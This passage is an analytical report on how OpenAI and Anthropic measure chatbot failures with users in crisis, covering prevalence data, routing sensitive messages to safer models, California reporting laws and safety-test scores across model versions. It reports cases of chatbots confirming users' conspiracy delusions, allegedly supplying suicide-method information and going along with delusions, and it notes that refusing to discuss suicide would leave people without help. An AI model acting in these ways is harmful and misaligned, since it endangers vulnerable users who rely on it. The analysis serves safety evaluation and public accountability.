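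OpenAI explains its figures by saying that emotional distress exists in every society, so some users of such a widely used product will be in distress. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (Edwards, 2025) treats the same data as a hint of how deeply chatbots may be affecting public health. The data fit both views. To choose between them, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without access to a chatbot, ideally assigning access at random. The lawsuits concern what ChatGPT wrote to particular people, which a prevalence rate doesn't show.

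### How many people get a bad reply

The 1.2 million figure includes users who tell ChatGPT about a suicide plan, whether they get an excellent answer or a terrible one. Working out how many people ChatGPT fails also requires knowing how often its replies to people in crisis are undesired.

Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* seems to have made the same mistake as heise online, treating a test score as a rate in real conversations. It reported that OpenAI had admitted ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. That figure apparently comes from the model's 91% score on the automated suicide test. The grader checked several safety conditions, so a reply could also fail for reasons unrelated to helplines.

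For real conversations, OpenAI published only relative reductions in undesired replies, of 65% to 80%. The number of people who still get an undesired reply depends on how common those replies were before and how many replies each person gets. The next table assumes that 1.2 million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide and applies a 65% reduction to two hypothetical starting rates.

| Undesired replies, before and after | People affected if each gets one reply | People affected if each gets 50 replies |
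|---|---|---|
| 10%, then 3.5% | 120,000, then 42,000 | 1.19 million, then 1.0 million |
| 1%, then 0.35% | 12,000, then 4,200 | 474,000, then 193,000 |

The last column gives the number of people who get at least one undesired reply. If a share p of replies is undesired and replies are independent, the chance of at least one undesired reply in 50 is 1 − (1 − p)^50. After the same 65% reduction, the number of people affected ranges from 4,200 to a million. In the top right cell, the number falls by only 16%, because someone who gets 50 replies is still likely to get an undesired one.

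Real replies are not independent. OpenAI has said its safeguards weaken in long conversations, so bad replies probably cluster, affecting fewer people but each of them more often. Many undesired replies may also be minor lapses. Still, a 65% fall in bad replies does not mean that 65% fewer people get one.

An absolute rate from OpenAI would help, but the detector's mistakes would distort it. False alarms would make the rate look better, since ChatGPT seldom responds badly to people who are not in distress. Missed cases would probably also make it look better, because the conversations a detector misses tend to have subtle signs of distress, which ChatGPT is likely to miss too when it replies.

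### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has come closer to publishing an absolute rate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often a chatbot might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Its two lead authors worked at Anthropic at the time.

One Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". For distorted beliefs, "severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, which Anthropic gives as "roughly 1 in 1,300". In one group of severe cases, Claude told users over dozens of messages that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services really were conspiring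 against them, and rarely suggested they see a professional.

The 0.076% figure is almost the same as OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, regardless of how ChatGPT replied, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude did something wrong.

They also looked for signs that the distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of all conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since people who act on bad advice may never come back to mention it. The researchers searched moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not give the share of severe cases that had consequences.

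The 0.076% has several weaknesses as a failure rate for people in crisis. It includes invented information that has nothing to do with mental illness. It is also a share of all conversations, including the roughly 40% about software development, rather than of those in which a user expressed a delusion. Claude models did the grading, and over 95% of their ratings came within one step of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-step scale, because it counts as a match a case that a person called moderate and the model called severe. Unlike OpenAI, the researchers did report recall for their first filter, which kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem.

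About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. This rate is more than twice OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicide, but it covers a broader category and counts conversations, so one person can be counted many times.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss many of these failures, and one that trained its model on such ratings might make them more common.

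Anthropic also runs a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk in conversations with Claude. When it finds them, a banner appears with helplines and other sources of human support. Anthropic does not say how often this happens. A count of these banners would overstate the number of people in crisis, because the classifier also flags fiction about suicide.

The company does publish absolute test scores, but the failure rate depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.5 responded inappropriately to 1.4% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In simulated conversations of several turns, it did so in 14% of scenarios. Neither figure measures how often it fails real users, because their mix of easy and hard conversations is unknown.

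In a separate study of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching or counselling chats, usually for safety reasons. The percentage alone doesn't show whether few requests were dangerous or Claude was too compliant.

### What California will make companies report

Two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates, the governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, starting on 1 July 2027. They must state how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office will post data from the reports online.

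The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Character.AI clearly fits this definition, and ChatGPT probably does too, since the exemption for business and research tools covers only bots used solely for those purposes.

The number of referrals will be a poor measure of how many users are in crisis. One person can receive several, and the total rises with the number of users and the sensitivity of the detector. A company whose detector misses most suicidal users will report a misleadingly low number. A referral also does not mean that the conversation went well. The Raines allege that ChatGPT sometimes gave their son a crisis resource together with information about suicide methods, and such a response would count as a referral under SB 243. The law requires "evidence-based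 methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but, as the Daily Journal points out, gives no guidance on which methods qualify.

An early draft of the California bill, dated 28 March 2025, would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to submit to regular outside audits. The second count resembles the Raines' tally of 1,275 mentions by ChatGPT. It would have been the closest thing to a public count of failures, but it would also have included cases where a chatbot gently asked whether someone was thinking of suicide. Both counts were removed before the bill passed. According to a later analysis for the Legislature, amendments had replaced the outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters over these and other changes.

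In 2026 California brought back audits for chatbots that children can use. A second law, Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's reporting duty. From July 2027 it also requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to record their test results. Their first independent audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before the chatbot's public release, whichever is later, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

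An auditor will be able to see how a company tested its safeguards, which outsiders cannot do now. The public will get only a high-level summary, and any full report that the state's attorney general obtains stays confidential. Neither law requires a company to publish how often its chatbot gives a bad reply to someone in crisis.

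## Routing sensitive conversations to other models

The October retraining improved only GPT-5 Instant. Paying users could still choose older models, including GPT-4o, which Adam Raine had used. For these models, OpenAI relied on routing, which it had announced a month earlier. With routing, ChatGPT automatically transfers a sensitive message to a model other than the one the user chose.

### How the router works

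When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT a router that uses the conversation's context to choose a model for each query. The options include a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through hidden intermediate steps before it answers.

On 2 September, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a second use for the router. ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which OpenAI's system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had chosen.

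Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI began testing the routing system on the last weekend of September. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the router acts on single messages, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT names the model that is answering if the user asks. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress.

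Because the switch is temporary, GPT-4o can answer one message, a safer model the next, and GPT-4o the one after that. Most messages from users in crisis look ordinary, so a router that judged each message alone would leave most of them to the original model. OpenAI's router also uses the conversation's context, so it may send more of these messages to a safer model, but the company has not said how much of the conversation it uses or what ends a switch.

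### The change of target in October

Reasoning models received these messages for only about a week. On 3 October, OpenAI released the retrained GPT-5 Instant and wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that it "performs just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such questions. Sensitive conversations would now go to GPT-5 Instant, which answers sooner, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the Auto setting, which lets the router choose. Users who had selected a reasoning model presumably stayed with it.

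After the change, routing affected users of older models such as GPT-4o, and Auto users whose messages would otherwise have gone to GPT-5 Thinking. It did not affect people already talking to GPT-5 Instant.

On 11 December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription, to a reasoning model. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still turn on reasoning themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. The announcement in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* covers switching "for reasoning" and does not mention sensitive conversations, so it does not establish whether safety routing continued on those plans.

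In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT. It probably then routed sensitive conversations to a newer instant model, but the *Model Release Notes* up to August 2026 do not name one.

### Do reasoning models handle a crisis better?

OpenAI expected reasoning models to handle sensitive conversations better because it trains them with a method it calls deliberative alignment. The method teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trains it to work out how they apply before it answers. OpenAI said its tests showed that these models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to trick.

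OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published that November, includes scores that can be used to check this expectation for people in crisis. They cover GPT-5 Thinking and both versions of GPT-5 Instant on the same difficult tests. The first three columns of figures below are compliance rates. The last two, calculated from them, show how much less often each model failed than the August model did.

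| Test | August model | GPT-5 Thinking | October model | Fall in failures with GPT-5 Thinking | Fall in failures with the October model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 25.1% | 46.6% | 94.4% | 29% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 81.2% | 98.6% | 40% | 96% |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 89.3% | 95.9% | 89.3% | 62% | none |
| Self-harm, user asks for instructions | 85.8% | 97.9% | 94.3% | 85% | 60% |

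In September, GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, was the best model OpenAI had to route sensitive conversations to. It scored higher than the August model on all four of these tests and at least as high on the system card's nine other categories of forbidden content, but it still failed more than half of the mental health conversations.

Reasoning helped much more with self-harm than with the other two areas. OpenAI had been training its models on self-harm since 2023, but it added guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance only with the October retraining. That fits with deliberative alignment, because a model can think carefully about how to apply a rule only if it has learned the rule. GPT-5 Thinking had more time than the August model to consider its answer to a deluded user, but probably little training in what a good answer was.

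The October model had that training and answered without hidden reasoning. It failed 5.6% of the mental health conversations, while GPT-5 Thinking failed 53.4%. GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning did not make up for its lack of that training. The next reasoning model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, also scored well below the October model on this test.

On self-harm, however, the October model did worse than GPT-5 Thinking. When users expressed an intention to harm themselves, the October model failed 10.7% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 4.1%. When users asked for instructions, the rates were 5.7% and 2.1%. OpenAI said the two models did equally well, but the October model scored better on delusions and emotional reliance and worse on self-harm. By these scores, the change of target on 3 October made routing much safer for users with delusions and somewhat less safe for suicidal users.

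The self-harm difference is less certain. The card does not give the number of test conversations, and the gap of 6.6 percentage points on expressed intent could be chance if there were 100 per model, though chance would be unlikely if there were 300. The October model also scored 93.3% on expressed intent in OpenAI's October addendum, four points higher than in the November card, so a change in the test or the grading can account for a good part of a gap this size. The gap of almost 48 points on mental health is too large to be explained by chance or by such a change.

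OpenAI says these tests typically consist of very long conversations, and that it seeded the earlier turns with bad replies from past models. A model that takes over from GPT-4o halfway through a chat may also have to respond well after another model has responded badly. The scores are therefore more relevant to routing than scores from single-message tests would be, although they do not represent ordinary use.

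If the November scores are reliable, the best model to route a conversation to depends on the kind of crisis. OpenAI could send conversations involving delusions or emotional reliance to the retrained instant model, and those involving self-harm to a reasoning model. The router would have to distinguish these crises, which is difficult when one person shows signs of several. Suicidal users would also wait longer for a reply. OpenAI has not published how much longer, or reported trying such a split.

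### What the router misses and what it diverts

A good target helps only if the router recognises the conversation. The failure rate after routing depends on both:

failure rate after routing = (share caught × target's failure rate) + (share missed × original model's failure rate)

The card has no scores for GPT-4o, so this estimate uses the August model instead, which had a failure rate of 74.9% on the mental health test. If the router caught half of the conversations and sent them to GPT-5 Thinking, the combined failure rate would be about 64%. If it sent them to the October model, the rate would be 40%. If the router caught 90%, the rates would be 56% and 13%, respectively. Better detection would have achieved little with GPT-5 Thinking, because that model also handled most of these conversations badly. With the October model, which rarely failed, most of the remaining failures would have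 come from conversations the router missed.

OpenAI has not published what share of sensitive conversations the router misses. The example also assumes that missed conversations are no harder than the ones the router catches, which is probably optimistic.

OpenAI also has not published how many ordinary messages the router diverts. Sensitive messages are so rare that even a low false alarm rate would divert many ordinary ones. OpenAI's October estimates add up to at most 900 sensitive messages per million. A router that caught all of them and misrouted 1% of the rest would divert about 11 ordinary messages for every sensitive one.

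The Decoder reported on a technical review by a user called Lex, who found that OpenAI's router often sent harmless messages with emotional or personal content to a stricter model, along with questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness. Users identified this model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name that does not appear in OpenAI's announcements, and found signs of another model for requests that might be illegal. One user's experiments can show that the router diverts harmless messages, but not how often this happens across all users' conversations.

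Sending a message to another model by mistake does less harm than banning an account by mistake, because the user still gets an answer. OpenAI therefore has a reason to set a low threshold for rerouting and accept many false alarms. It seems to have done so, since it widened the trigger from acute distress to emotional topics.

The largest gap in the published evidence is how routing affects the users whose messages are transferred. OpenAI reported a 65% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but did not separate the effect of routing from the effects of its other changes. The company has published nothing on whether users sought help afterwards, felt rebuffed by the change of tone, or moved to another chatbot.

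OpenAI could compare routing targets with an A/B test, sending some suicidal users to a reasoning model and others to an instant one, provided it considers both safe. It ran A/B tests before launching GPT-5.1, giving different users different models and comparing the results. It warns that small tests have wide margins of error because undesired responses are so rare, so this one would have to be large. In the November card, OpenAI names routing to "specific safer models" as a step it might take if a new model does badly after launch. It would need the same evidence to know whether that step works.

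### Objections from users

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users on 12 August after people who preferred it complained. Less than seven weeks later, these users found that ChatGPT sometimes answered with a different model even when they had chosen GPT-4o.

Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn routing off and often could not tell when it had happened. One user complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". According to The Decoder, others found the system patronising and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting adults.

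Responding to these complaints for OpenAI, Turley explained the switching but did not offer a way to opt out. He said ChatGPT tells users which model is active when they ask, but this helps only those who already suspect a switch. OpenAI could address this by labelling each transferred reply, which would leave the safeguard in place.

The demand for an opt-out is harder to meet. The people most likely to use it are those most attached to GPT-4o, including some whom OpenAI's guidance on emotional reliance is meant to protect. But people also have other reasons to want a particular model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), which examines the #Keep4o protest, describes users who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it. Many saw the choice of model as a matter of principle and were angrier because OpenAI had forced the change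 on them.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the same movement by theme. One theme was routing and other changes OpenAI made to the model's behaviour. The largest, with 30% of posts, was people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. Both studies draw on posts from a protest movement, so they show why people objected, but not what share of routed users minded or whether those users received worse replies.

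### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the removal.

OpenAI's two reasons were that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that newer models now offered what its admirers had asked for, including a warmer style, more support for creative work and more control over tone. The post does not mention safety or the lawsuits, but it promises to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses", a complaint similar to those about routing.

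To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, gives a further reason for GPT-4o's retirement. People briefed on the decision said OpenAI officials had explained in internal meetings that they were scrapping the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. This account relies on unnamed sources, but it is compatible with OpenAI's own explanation of low use, which would have made a troublesome model easier to give up.

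The Journal noted that the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o could amount to hundreds of thousands of people. They all paid at least $20 a month and had to pick the model from a submenu for each new chat, so they particularly wanted it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another revolt before the deadline, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

Routing protects a GPT-4o user only when the router detects a sensitive message. Retiring the model also prevents its failures on messages the router would have missed, but it takes the model away from everyone who used it harmlessly. OpenAI retired GPT-4o almost six months after the Raines' lawsuit. For most of that time, it kept offering the model to paying users with the router as a safeguard.

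OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left it available through its API, which other companies use to build products. OpenAI has described safety routing only as a feature of ChatGPT, so a company that builds a companion chatbot on GPT-4o would have to supply its own protection. Removing GPT-4o also does not prevent failures in later models. Mathias Habib's parents say his conversation with ChatGPT about suicide took place more than six weeks after GPT-4o was removed.

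## Whether the gains held in later models and long conversations

ChatGPT's default model changes every few months, and each new model goes through its own post-training. OpenAI therefore has to reproduce the October 2025 improvement each time, while also training for other goals such as a livelier style. The test scores in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, partly show how well it did. Most of the gain on delusions and emotional reliance lasted, but the self-harm scores rose and fell from one model to the next.

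### GPT-5.1 Instant, the first successor

On 12 November 2025, less than six weeks after the retrained model came out, OpenAI published scores for its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant. The table compares the two models on offline evaluations. The last column gives results from A/B tests that OpenAI ran on real users before launching GPT-5.1 Instant.

| Test | Compliance, October model | Compliance, GPT-5.1 Instant | Failures, October model | Failures, GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Instant in A/B tests |
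|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 94.4% | 88.3% | 5.6% | 11.7% | slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | 98.6% | 94.5% | 1.4% | 5.5% | worse, low confidence |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 89.3% | 90.9% | 10.7% | 9.1% | no change, low confidence |
| Self-harm, user asks for instructions | 94.3% | 95.0% | 5.7% | 5.0% | (one result for all self-harm) |

OpenAI called GPT-5.1 Instant's declines on mental health and emotional reliance slight, and compliance fell by four to six percentage points. But the failure rate doubled on mental health and almost quadrupled on emotional reliance. If the mental health test still had more than 1,000 conversations, as it did in October, the increase on that test is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.1 Instant still kept 91% of the October improvement over the August model on mental health and 86% on emotional reliance.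 The August model's failure rates on the two tests were 74.9% and 31.2%.

OpenAI did not explain the decline. It described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its predecessor and better at following instructions, and both qualities could counteract the October training. Users may grow attached more easily to a more conversational model, and a model that follows instructions more closely may go along with a user's delusions for longer.

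The A/B tests provide little evidence of whether responses got better or worse, because undesired responses are so rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains an undesired response and OpenAI gives each model 100,000 conversations. Each model should produce about ten undesired responses, but chance alone could easily produce seven for one model and thirteen for the other. A test of that size would detect a tripling in the rate but miss an increase of a third.

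Only one of the A/B results on these topics came with high confidence, and it contradicted the offline test. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning model released at the same time, did better than GPT-5 Thinking on emotional reliance with real users, although it scored lower offline (78.5% versus 81.2%). Both results can be correct because the offline conversations are close to a worst case. A model can improve in the mild cases that make up most real use and get worse in the severe ones. An average over all users would then hide the change that matters more to a company trying to protect its most vulnerable users.

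### The same two models, scored twice

The November card also contains new scores for the August and October models, which OpenAI had already compared in its October addendum. Several of these scores differ from the earlier ones, although the models had not changed.

| Test | August to October model, October addendum | August to October model, November card | Fall in failures, October addendum | Fall in failures, November card |
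|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% to 92.6% | 25.1% to 94.4% | 90% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% to 97.6% | 68.8% to 98.6% | 95% | 96% |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 87.4% to 93.3% | 89.3% to 89.3% | 47% | none |
| Self-harm, user asks for instructions | 80.5% to 89.0% | 85.8% to 94.3% | 44% | 60% |

In conversations where a user expresses an intention to harm themselves, the retraining had cut failures by almost half according to the first set of scores, but not at all according to the second. OpenAI's October post, which used yet another test or scoring method, reported a 61% reduction for self-harm. The reductions for mental health and emotional reliance varied much less between sets of scores. The August model's score on emotional reliance rose by 18 points, but the percentage reduction in failures hardly changed.

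OpenAI did not explain the differences. It probably changed the test conversations, since it also changed the list of categories. For example, "harassment/threatening" became "harassment", and OpenAI added a category for violence. The August model's score for protecting personal data also rose from 87.6% in the October addendum to 96.6% in November. Because the model was the same, the rise must have come from a change in the test or from random variation.

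New conversations in the self-harm test could explain why the gain vanished. OpenAI draws these tests from its existing models' failures, and by November those models included the October model. If OpenAI added some of that model's failures to the test, its score would fall, while the August model's score would hold up or rise. The scores on expressed intent fit this pattern, with the October model losing four points and the August model gaining two. But the October model's score rose on the other three tests, so this can't be the whole explanation.

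OpenAI could also have revised the policy or the grader, and a new version of either may judge the same response differently. The score could also have changed by chance, since a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. A drop from 93.3% to 89.3% on the test of expressed intent would be within the normal range of random variation if the test had 300 conversations, but not if it had 1,000.

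Models should be compared only within one card, where they presumably faced the same test. Even those comparisons can be unreliable, because the October addendum was one card and its self-harm result was not reproduced when the test was repeated. The clinicians' ratings are therefore better evidence that the October retraining helped with suicide and self-harm. The clinicians counted 52% fewer undesired replies than with GPT-4o.

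### Tests in which the user answers back

In the offline evaluations described so far, OpenAI gives a model a fixed conversation and grades its reply to the last message. Another model wrote the earlier replies, so the model being tested never has to deal with the consequences of its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) also reports dynamic evaluations, which remove this limit.

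In a dynamic evaluation, a simulated user talks with the model over many turns and reacts to each reply. OpenAI describes these users as realistic but adversarial, so they push the model towards a bad answer. If the model goes along with a delusion in the third turn, the simulated user can build on it in the fourth. A grader checks every reply, and the score is the share that do not violate policy.

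When the user is simulated, two models no longer get the same test, because each model's replies affect what the simulated user says next. The result also depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a person in crisis, and OpenAI has not published evidence on that.

In the next table, the first three columns of scores come from dynamic evaluations. The last comes from the ordinary offline test for self-harm, which by then had become a single category. OpenAI never released a GPT-5.4 Instant.

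| Model | Mental health, dynamic | Emotional reliance, dynamic | Self-harm, dynamic | Self-harm, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.4% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% | 87.8% |

On mental health, GPT-5.2 Instant regained what GPT-5.1 Instant had lost, and its successors stayed at or near 100%. The results are encouraging for the simulated conversations, but a test that every new model passes can no longer show which model is better. OpenAI had adopted dynamic tests partly because earlier tests had the same problem.

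Self-harm results, by contrast, worsened after GPT-5.2 Instant. The failure rate rose from 2.4% to 7.6% and then to 8.7% on the dynamic test, and from 6.4% to 12.2% on the offline test. The worsening is more believable because two tests with different designs both show it.

OpenAI accurately described GPT-5.5 Instant as "largely comparable" to GPT-5.3 Instant. But the larger drop came between GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, so a comparison with GPT-5.2 Instant would have looked considerably worse. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it can accept a series of small declines without ever reporting how large the total decline is.

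OpenAI's check for significance makes such drift easy to miss. Its offline tests use an exact paired McNemar test, which ignores every conversation that both models passed or both failed and checks whether the rest split evenly. If two models got different verdicts on 40 out of 400 conversations, the split would have to be at least 27 to 13, a net change of 3.5 percentage points, to count as significant at the usual 5% level. After any smaller decline, the models would be treated as comparable, and two such declines in a row could add up to almost seven points.

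The emotional reliance scores look precise but may rest on little data. The failure rate rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, yet OpenAI reported that the increase was not statistically significant. If each reply counted as an independent observation, about 150 replies per model would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Either the test is small, or the failures came from a few conversations that went badly throughout.

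OpenAI also watched for undesired responses while it tried GPT-5.5 Instant on real users, and saw no increase in any of the three areas.

### What a score of 91.3% means for a conversation

The dynamic score counts replies, not whole conversations, so it can seem more reassuring than it should. One bad reply in a conversation may be enough to harm a person in crisis.

If each GPT-5.5 Instant reply has a 91.3% chance of complying, independent of the others, the chance that all n replies in a conversation comply is 0.913^n. For 20 replies that is about 16%, so about five out of six conversations would contain at least one violation. The same calculation gives 3% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 62% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 21% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The six-point gap in score between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Instant becomes a 46-point gap in the share of 20-reply conversations without a violation.

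Replies in the same conversation are not independent. A model that has accepted a false premise once is likely to accept it again, because its earlier reply is now part of the text it continues. An adversarial user who has found a weak spot will keep exploiting it, and some scenarios are harder than others. These factors concentrate failures in fewer conversations. For instance, if each conversation with a failure had failures in half of its replies, 82.6% of conversations would have none. If every reply in those conversations failed, 91.3% of conversations would have none.

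So the same published score is compatible with both 16% and 91%. OpenAI must know the real figure, because it grades every reply, but it has published only the average. The average also weights all violations equally, although a reply that hints at a method does more damage than one that doesn't recommend seeking help.

None of these percentages measures performance in ordinary use. OpenAI runs the offline safety tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that ChatGPT uses alongside the model.

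### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6

OpenAI published three more sets of scores between July and September 2026. They include the best self-harm result since GPT-5.2 Instant, followed soon after by a significant decline.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reported good dynamic scores for GPT-5.5, the reasoning model of that generation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covered a new family of three models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, and reported much lower scores for GPT-5.5 than the April card had.

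| Dynamic test | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.1% | 82.0% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.1% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Self-harm | 93.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 94.7% | 90.5% |

GPT-5.5's failure rate on OpenAI's mental health test rose from 1.9% to 18.0% in eleven weeks. OpenAI says that comparison scores come from the latest version of each model, so an update may have made GPT-5.5 worse. OpenAI may also have made the test harder.

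In the July card, the scores of the three older models, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 Thinking, are identical to those in the April card to the third decimal place. Even their scores for hateful content match, although OpenAI wrote in July that it had merged this test with the one for harassment, and scores from a merged test would be unlikely to match the old ones exactly. OpenAI seems to have reprinted the older models' scores and rerun only the newer models. If it did the same for the dynamic tests, the apparent drop on mental health from GPT-5.4 Thinking's 98.5% to GPT-5.5's 82.0% may come from comparing two different tests.

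The comparison between GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models is more reliable, since OpenAI probably tested them together. It shows that all three new models fixed the mental health problem. But Sol had the highest self-harm failure rate in this test, at 14.4% against 5.3% for Terra, even though it is the most capable and expensive of the three.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on updates to ChatGPT from 6 August, returns to the models that answer quickly, covering three successive versions of GPT-5.5 Instant and the new versions of Sol and Luna that replaced it. OpenAI ran Sol and Luna at their lowest reasoning settings because most people use them that way.

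| Model | Mental health, dynamic | Emotional reliance, dynamic | Self-harm, dynamic | Self-harm, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% | 93.4% |
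| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% | 93.2% |

The June update is the clearest case after October 2025 of OpenAI reducing a failure by changing a model. The self-harm failure rate fell from 15.6% to 6.3% on the offline test and from 16.1% to 3.3% on the dynamic test. OpenAI made this improvement within one model generation, so it need not have come from a new base model or greater general ability. The June update also did no worse than the May update on mental health or emotional reliance.

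Part of that progress was lost six weeks later with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the dynamic self-harm test three times as often, at a rate of 9.9%. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant but released the model anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during trials with real users. Luna's failure rate was almost as high, at 8.9%. On the offline test, neither model did significantly worse than the June update, which suggests that they do worse mainly when a conversation develops in response to their own replies.

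OpenAI's defence is partly convincing. If bad replies to suicidal users had tripled across ChatGPT, even a modest online trial would probably have caught the increase. But a trial can miss an increase confined to long and difficult conversations, because few users have them, and dynamic tests are designed to find those failures. OpenAI said it would investigate why its offline and online results differed, a promise it had also made in May.

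Earlier results also changed in this document. On the dynamic self-harm test, GPT-5.3 Instant's score fell from 92.4% in the May card to 81.6% in August, and GPT-5.5 Instant's fell from 91.3% to 83.9%, which put GPT-5.5 Instant ahead. GPT-5.3 Instant's score on self-harm requests that include images fell from 99.3% to 87.1%. OpenAI warned that its policies, graders and test conversations change over time and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable. Changes in the measurement moved the self-harm score by as much as most new models did.

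In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three dynamic tests. Two cheaper models released later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did not differ significantly from their GPT-5.6 counterparts. If those counterparts still had the weakness on self-harm, users of the cheaper models probably did not get Astra's improvement.

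OpenAI's general alignment training for Astra included examples of how to respond to signs of mental health problems, along with others on matters such as using common sense when acting on its own. OpenAI hoped the model would develop judgement that carries over to new situations. The mental health tests cannot show whether it did, because OpenAI builds them from kinds of failure it already knows about.

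A model could score 100% on every test in this series by refusing to discuss suicide at all, but this would leave without help many of the people the tests are meant to protect. OpenAI therefore also measured how often Astra refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics. Astra handled more harmful requests safely than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models did, and it refused fewer harmless ones.

### An estimate for real conversations

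In July 2026, OpenAI also published an absolute rate of bad replies in ordinary use, which its October 2025 results had not included. It predicted that 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies, or about 200 per million, would violate its mental health policy, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5.

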